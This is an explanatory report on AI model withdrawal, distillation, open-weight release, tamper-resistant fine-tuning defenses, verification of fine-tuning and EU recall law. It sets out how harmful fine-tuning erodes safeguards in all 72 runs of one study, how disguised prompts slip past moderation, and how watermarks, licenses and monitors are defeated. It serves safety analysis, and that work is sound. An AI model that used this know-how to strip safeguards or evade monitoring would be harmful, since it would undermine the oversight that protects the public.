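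The cutoff did not happen. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's models would stay in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, and that the agreement strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs. OpenAI credited technical progress by both companies but did not explain in its announcement what they had built.

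### When the customer is a competitor

OpenAI sells its own coding tool, Codex, so it had a commercial reason to weaken Cursor. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC, argued that the withdrawal turned access to models into a means of competing and strengthened Codex.

The outcome gives some support to OpenAI's explanation, since a company that wanted only to hurt a rival would be unlikely to agree to supply it with Astra. But the threat of a cutoff also gave OpenAI bargaining power, and it got better terms. Outsiders can't tell which motive drove OpenAI, and it may well have had both.

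Other customers have similar worries. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly sell products that compete with those of their customers, such as the design company Canva. Some investors have warned software developers that Anthropic may keep its best technology for itself. But selling access to models still brings both companies billions of dollars, and a dominant supplier that cut off its rivals could face an antitrust investigation.

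Using withdrawal for commercial ends also makes it less useful for safety. Customers who have seen an operator cut off a competitor may doubt the operator when it later says it is withdrawing a model because of a danger. Contracts could help, for instance by requiring the operator to state whether a withdrawal is for safety, a breach of terms or business reasons, and to give longer notice when it is for business reasons. Cursor's contract already limited withdrawal in one way, since OpenAI could use the ownership clause only for a short time after the sale.

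### What withdrawal can't recover

Withdrawing a model stops it from producing new answers but leaves the old ones in circulation. Suppose a tuned model misbehaves on a share *p* of requests and receives *v* requests a month. If it runs for *d* months before anyone discovers the fault and for another *w* months before the operator withdraws it, it will produce about

*pv*(*d* + *w*)

bad answers. The insurer's model drafts 10,000 letters a month. If 0.1% of them are bad and the fault goes unnoticed for two months, the speed of the withdrawal makes this difference:

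| Time from discovery to withdrawal | Bad letters in total |
|---|---|
| Same day | 20 |
| Two weeks | About 25 |
| Three months | 50 |
| Six months | 80 |

Even an instant withdrawal leaves 20 bad letters, and only earlier detection would reduce that number. Somebody also has to find them among 20,000 letters. If the operator keeps logs for 30 days, it still has about half of the letters, and it will lose more each day unless it preserves the logs as soon as it learns of the fault. The insurer probably has copies of all the letters, but neither company can undo the disclosure if a neighbor has already read one.

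Programs that a model wrote will also keep running after it is withdrawn, along with any security flaws in them. By contrast, programs that send requests to the model will fail, and their owners will soon notice. If a company had used one of Dubiński and colleagues' insecure-code models as a programming assistant, switching off the model would not have repaired the company's software. Its engineers would still have had to find the affected code, which would have been much easier if they had recorded which parts the model wrote.

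### Models trained on the outputs

The hardest thing to take back is another model that has learned from the original's answers. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers to many prompts and trains a second model to give similar ones. The method can be the same supervised fine-tuning that the insurer used, with the hosted model's answers in place of a claims handler's letters. The second model rarely matches the original in everything, but it has its own weights, so it still works if the first operator withdraws the original.

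In an August 2026 risk report cited by 龙, Anthropic warned that a distilled model could inherit dangerous abilities and reach the public without adequate safeguards, however well the original was protected. A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible. An operator can limit how many answers an account collects and ban accounts that collect too many, but collecting answers for distillation can look the same as ordinary work. Advocates of open-source software think the open models produced by distillation help developers defend against cyberattacks.

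Musk admitted that xAI had violated the terms covering this practice. Ending Cursor's contract could have made it harder for SpaceX to collect more answers through the tool, but OpenAI could not have retrieved any that SpaceX already had. That may be why the new agreement covers the use of outputs as well as access to the models.

Distillation can spread a fault unintentionally. If the insurer lost its tuned model, it might train an open-weight replacement on the letters it had saved, provided the operator's terms allowed this. It would first need to remove any letters that disclosed medical details to neighbors, because the new model would be trained to imitate them.

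### Dependence on continued access

The more a customer relies on a hosted model, the more harm it does to withdraw the model and the harder it is for the operator to do so. If the operator knows that an insurer uses its model to draft every letter it sends, it may hesitate over a fault it would have acted on in the first week of use, much as the company in Mylius's scenario delayed its shutdown.

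Routine retirements also burden customers. OpenAI removed its o3 model from ChatGPT in August 2026 after 90 days' notice. In *OpenAI Retired o3 From ChatGPT Today*, Park (2026) argued that the main burden fell on developers who had to rebuild their workflows. Customers with tuned models have even more to rebuild.

Some customers respond by depending less on any one supplier. Cursor already offered models from Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI's, so a cutoff by one of them would have made its product worse but not shut it down. 龙 reported that Cursor and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had both begun training their own models. Doing so is a sensible precaution against a lost contract or a sudden government order, but the original operator can't test, monitor or switch off those models.

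## What the developer can still do after releasing weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives up most of its control over the model. It can no longer see who trains the model or on what data, and it can't switch off the copies. Nearly all of its remaining influence comes from choices it made before release or depends on other people's cooperation.

### Action by action

Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a developer loses its powers over each downloaded copy separately. For example, it can still switch off a version it hosts while downloaded copies keep running elsewhere.

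| Action | Effect of releasing the weights | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting customers and training methods | Ends it | Anyone can download the model and train it by any method |
| Screening training data | Ends it | Users train on their own machines and send the developer no file |
| Testing and auditing tuned models | Weakens it | The developer can test versions that people publish, but it rarely has their training data and can't hold a version back |
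| Monitoring use | Ends it | Prompts and outputs stay on the user's machines |
| Acting against users | Weakens it | The developer can enforce its license or report a user to a hosting site, but the user's copy still works |
| Updating the model | Weakens it | The developer can publish a repaired version but can't make anyone install it |
| Withdrawing the model | Weakens it for new users and ends it for existing copies | The developer can delete its own download page, but not files on other people's machines |
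| Deciding what to release next | Leaves it intact | Nobody gets the next model's weights until the developer publishes them |

The developer can still get some indirect evidence of misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest watching for abuse of similar hosted models, since people may misuse downloaded ones in the same ways. They acknowledge that this doesn't restore the developer's view of how people use the released model. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

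Other companies can also apply some of these controls. If the insurer rents a fine-tuned Llama model from Microsoft instead of running its own copy, Microsoft can screen the training file and monitor the traffic, though a customer it turns away can train the model elsewhere.

### A misuse discovered after a month

Suppose a developer launches a model on March 1. On April 1, a bank reports that fraudsters are using a fine-tuned version to write letters impersonating an insurer and asking claimants for their bank details.

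If the model is closed and its operator keeps logs for 30 days, the operator can search those logs for the letters the bank has received. It can suspend the accounts that generated the letters, disable the tuned model and its checkpoints, and look for other models trained on the same file. It can also add a filter that same day that applies to every other customer.

If the developer released the weights, it has no logs to search. It can't tell from the letters who ran the model, and may not even be able to tell which model wrote them. If the fraudsters shared their tuned version online, the developer can test it and ask the hosting site to remove it. It can also warn the public and publish a version with stronger safeguards. None of these steps prevents the fraudsters from writing more letters with the copy they already have.

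An update works much better against accidents than against deliberate misuse. If 95% of the organizations running the model installed the repaired version, accidental harm might fall by about 95%, but fraud would hardly change, because the fraudsters would be among the 5% that didn't install it. Updating also means extra work for honest users. If the insurer had tuned the original weights, it would have to tune the repaired version too and test its letters again.

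### Licenses and hosting sites

A license can forbid certain uses of the weights. It works best against organizations that are easy to identify and find, and that have something to lose. An insurer's lawyers would read the license before anyone downloaded the model, but a fraudster who keeps a private copy has no reason to read it.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which Chinese military researchers allegedly used although the license prohibited it. Tse and colleagues also report that when people modify a model and upload the result, the new version does not reliably keep the original license restrictions.

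Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope. These sites can remove models that have been modified for harmful purposes, and they could check the identity of people who download the riskiest ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, removal is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. This helps because casual users often depend on skilled ones to remove a model's safeguards and share the result. But anyone who has already saved a copy can still use it and upload it to another site.

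### Tracing marks

Developers can try to make a model or its outputs traceable. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text a model generates. A fingerprint is a pattern in the model itself that helps an investigator tell which base model a tuned version came from. Tse and colleagues say that both make anonymous misuse harder, even though people can defeat them with some effort.

A fingerprint is useless against a private copy unless an investigator can access the model. A watermark can appear in text from a private copy if the user hasn't removed it, so it might show that the fraudsters' letters came from the developer's model. It wouldn't show who wrote them, because everyone downloaded the same file. The developer could put a different mark in each copy if it required people to register before downloading, but a registered user could still pass a copy to somebody else.

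### Choices that last inside the copy

Decisions about the original training data are more durable, because private copies of the model still reflect them. If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, a user can't give it that ability just by removing its refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of training data can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defenses added later, though it may also remove useful abilities.

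Filtering training data has limits, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt or let the model search for it. Researchers also don't know exactly which training material produces which abilities, so a developer may remove too little. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data when it trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction.

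The developer can also delay the release and use the time to look for problems. In August 2026 Z.AI, citing the risk of misuse, gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners first. It then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. If a fault appears during the hosted stage, it can still be fixed for everyone. After publication, the developer can only withhold later versions, and private users keep the old one.

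Withholding the next model limits what that user gets, because a two-year-old model may be much less useful than a new one, especially against defenders with newer tools. But another developer may publish an equally capable model in the meantime. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

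In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the larger model. Developers had usually tested how often the released model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) explains that such tests miss what happens after a determined user changes the model.

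The researchers imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned unreleased versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI calls a model's capability "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, this means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known biological threat. The researchers compared the tuned versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers.

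| Comparison | Result for the tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3, on OpenAI's biology tests | Slightly better on one test and worse on the others |
| o3, on outside biology tests | About the same on average |
| o3, on cybersecurity | Worse |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing, on outside biology tests | About 3 to 5 points better |
| Human experts, on finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that the model did not reach High capability in either field. The results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

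The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the added risk, because the researchers did not tune those models in the same way. But the tests could only use the methods available in 2025, and people who have the weights can apply any better method that researchers discover later. A closed model's operator can repeat its tests and withdraw the model if the results change.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methodology before the release. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered six of the 17 urgent and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of those. The sixth was for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them.

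The review was also narrow. OpenAI did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea, or what might happen if a better-funded company retrained the model and published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report. METR says it did not change its conclusions, although it removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request.

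Passing tests like these gives limited reassurance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Risk can also grow substantially over a series of releases if each developer accepts a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

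### Six defenses and 72 runs

A developer could worry less about private copies if its safeguards survived further training. Researchers have proposed many ways to achieve this. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 of them and found two main strategies. "Anchoring" tries to stop a model from learning harmful behavior. "Self-destruction" lets the harmful training proceed but tries to make it ruin the model's general abilities, so the attacker gets nothing useful.

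Researchers usually test these defenses against a fixed amount of harmful training. But anyone who has the weights can keep training, and the developer can't strengthen the defense after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore applied each of six defenses to four open-weight models, with 7 or 8 billion weights apiece, and kept training them on harmful examples. They did this with three training settings, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured the model's harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and its accuracy on general questions.

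In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1, under the most aggressive setting, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model reached 0.528, so the defenses made almost no difference.

Other results under that setting were more varied.

| Defense and model | Harmfulness at the end | General accuracy at release | General accuracy at the end |
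|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 45.1% | 53.7% |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 57.4% | 50.1% |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 45.5% | 25.5% |
| VAA on Zephyr | At most 0.069 | 42.5% | 37.8% |

The attacker did best against Vaccine on Llama 2, where the model became both more harmful and more accurate. VAA partly succeeded on Qwen3, because the model became harmful but lost much of its general ability.

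VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception to the pattern. The model's harmfulness stayed very low at every checkpoint in all three settings. But even before any attack, VAA lowered Zephyr's score on general questions from 66.4% to 42.5%. Honest users would have to accept that loss too, and might well choose a different model. The researchers also can't say whether the protection would survive even longer training.

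The study used one set of harmful examples, ran each combination only once, and tested no defense that works mainly by removing harmful information from a model's internal activity. Still, the increases in all 72 cases are strong evidence that a good result after a short attack doesn't show that a safeguard will last.

### A later defense

Earlier defenses often prepare a model for a short simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes PATCHER, which simulates much longer attacks and trains the model to stay safe after them. PATCHER reuses each simulated attack many times to reduce computation, but the basic version still takes more than twice as long as ordinary safety training.

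In the main test, the researchers took versions of a small Qwen model (1.5 billion weights) with different defenses and fine-tuned them on a mixture of harmful examples and school mathematics. The version with ordinary safety training then gave harmful answers to 56.0% of the prompts in one benchmark, compared with 18.2% for the version with PATCHER. Vaccine and Booster, two of the defenses from the 72-run study, did no better than ordinary safety training, at 72.6% and 57.4%.

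This is an improvement, but it doesn't show whether the protection lasts. When the harmful examples came from a source unlike the one used to build the defense, the rate with PATCHER was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% with ordinary safety training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. The published comparisons don't test PATCHER with the 72-run procedure, so the two sets of results can't be ranked directly.

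Defenses that only delay an attack may be more valuable in a closed service than in a model with released weights, because the operator of a closed service decides how long each job runs and can test the model when training stops. A user with a private copy of the weights decides how long to train and whether to test the model.

### What open weights offer

The insurer still has good reasons to want the weights. If it runs a model on its own machines, claimants' medical details can stay in the building. It doesn't need to weigh an operator's logging rules against its promises to claimants, and its staff can keep drafting letters when the internet fails.

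The insurer also gains continuity, because nobody else can set a shutdown date for its own copy. A contract dispute or a government order to the developer wouldn't stop that copy from working either. The insurer can keep a version it has tested thoroughly and replace it when it chooses. It can also hire a different company to host or tune the model, so it depends less on any one supplier.

Outside researchers benefit even more. They can examine a model's activations, repeat another team's experiment and check a developer's safety claims without asking permission. Much of the evidence about closed fine-tuning comes from this kind of work. The SLDR repair, the study of 150 checkpoints and the CANARY audit all used open-weight models, because outsiders can't run those experiments on GPT-4.1's internals. Tse and colleagues add that security teams can adapt open models to their own defenses, and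 that local developers can tune them for languages that large companies neglect.

To get these benefits, the insurer would have to secure its machines, install fixes and run its own safety tests, with no operator checking for mistakes. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which a small insurer might have to rent from a cloud company. It would then lose some of the independence and privacy it wanted, though it could still move its weights to another host.

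### Checking what a closed service does

Customers of a closed service have to take much of the operator's work on trust. The insurer sends in 50 letters and gets back a model identifier. It can see whether the drafts look right, but not whether the operator used all 50 letters, followed the requested settings or later swapped in a cheaper model. Even an honest operator can't easily prove that it did the work correctly without revealing its weights.

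A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation is correct without revealing its contents, but the method is currently far too slow for this purpose. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a system that needs up to 15 extra minutes to produce one token from a model with 13 billion weights.

They propose a cheaper method called AFTUNE, which works like a spot check on a company's accounts.

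1. **Commit.** The operator divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few steps of training. It records the numbers that enter and leave each block, and sends the customer a short code computed from them, known as a hash. If the operator later changed the record, the hash would no longer match.
2. **Choose.** After the job, the customer picks blocks to check. The operator doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.
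3. **Repeat.** A protected area of the operator's hardware, which the operator itself can't tamper with, runs those blocks again and compares the results with the record.
4. **Report.** The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the weights.

The method can also check the model's later answers. The odds of catching a dishonest operator follow the same math as for prompts in a safety test. 300 random checks would catch the operator about 95% of the time if 1% of the blocks were wrong, but only about 3% of the time if one block in 10,000 were wrong.

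Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on open-source models and report modest overhead. An operator would still have to adopt it, publish a hash of its base model and provide the protected hardware. Even then, a customer could verify only that the operator followed the agreed procedure. A model trained according to that procedure can still disclose a claimant's medical details, so the insurer would also need safety tests.

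With open weights, the insurer can train the model itself or check a contractor's work directly. The insurer also knows which version is running because it holds the file.

### Whether weak screening makes the two equivalent

The case for keeping weights closed looks weaker if the operator's checks are poor. A dishonest customer may get a harmful dataset past the screen, and even the best auditing agent described earlier missed more than four in ten harmful jobs. Once the customer has a working model that doesn't refuse requests, they may seem to have everything open weights would have given them.

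Toh and Jain reply that an operator can still detect misuse of a closed model and revoke access, whereas nobody can revoke a downloaded copy. The customer has to send every harmful request through the operator's machines. If a monitor catches only 1% of harmful prompts, the chance that it misses all of the first 300 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Even a poor monitor is likely to detect someone who sends many harmful prompts, and one confirmed case is enough for the operator to switch the model off.

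Keeping weights closed also limits the spread of harmful models. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model can share access to it, but can't upload the weights for strangers to copy. If the operator disables the model, everyone using it loses access at once. With open weights, one skilled team can remove the safeguards and give the resulting model to people who couldn't have removed them on their own.

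But the argument assumes that monitoring works when screening has failed, and a customer who disguises the training data to get past screening may also disguise the prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool caught an average of 0.03% of disguised prompts on the CIFR benchmark. At that rate, it would have about a 91% chance of missing all of the first 300. The linear probe did far better, but customers can't tell whether their operator uses one.

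Misuse that takes many requests is also easier to catch. A scam needs thousands of letters, so the operator has many chances to notice it. But if a single answer gives somebody dangerous instructions, the operator may discover the problem only after the harm is irreversible. A closed model with weak screening offers much less protection against this kind of harm.

A closed model that customers can fine-tune is therefore not equivalent to open weights, provided the operator monitors its use and acts on what it finds. Otherwise, the public gets little of the safety that closed weights make possible, and customers still give up the privacy and independence of having their own copy.

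### Withdrawal and recall under EU law

Regulators can order a developer to act, but they can't give it control over copies that other people hold. Article 93 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

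The Act defines withdrawal as preventing an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. These definitions cover complete AI systems, so it is less clear what they require for a model on its own. In practice, a developer could do roughly the following.

| Request | If the model is closed | If the weights are public |
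|---|---|---|
| Restrict availability | Block new customers in the EU, or stop offering fine-tuning there | Block downloads from its own site in the EU and ask other sites to do the same |
| Withdraw | Stop supplying the model through its own service and its cloud partners | Delete its own files and ask hosting sites to remove theirs |
| Recall | Disable the base model and every tuned version | Ask users to delete their copies, with no way to check |

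If the operator of a closed model can't reliably separate EU customers from others, it can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this after releasing the weights.

De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the EU AI Act still applies after a developer publishes a model's weights, because it covers any model made available in the EU, including one posted on Hugging Face. The Act exempts open-source models from most obligations unless they pose a systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that modifies a model also becomes a provider under EU rules if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That would help against a business with an office in Paris, but would do little against an anonymous user with a private copy.

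According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. The Code therefore encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will use the weights.
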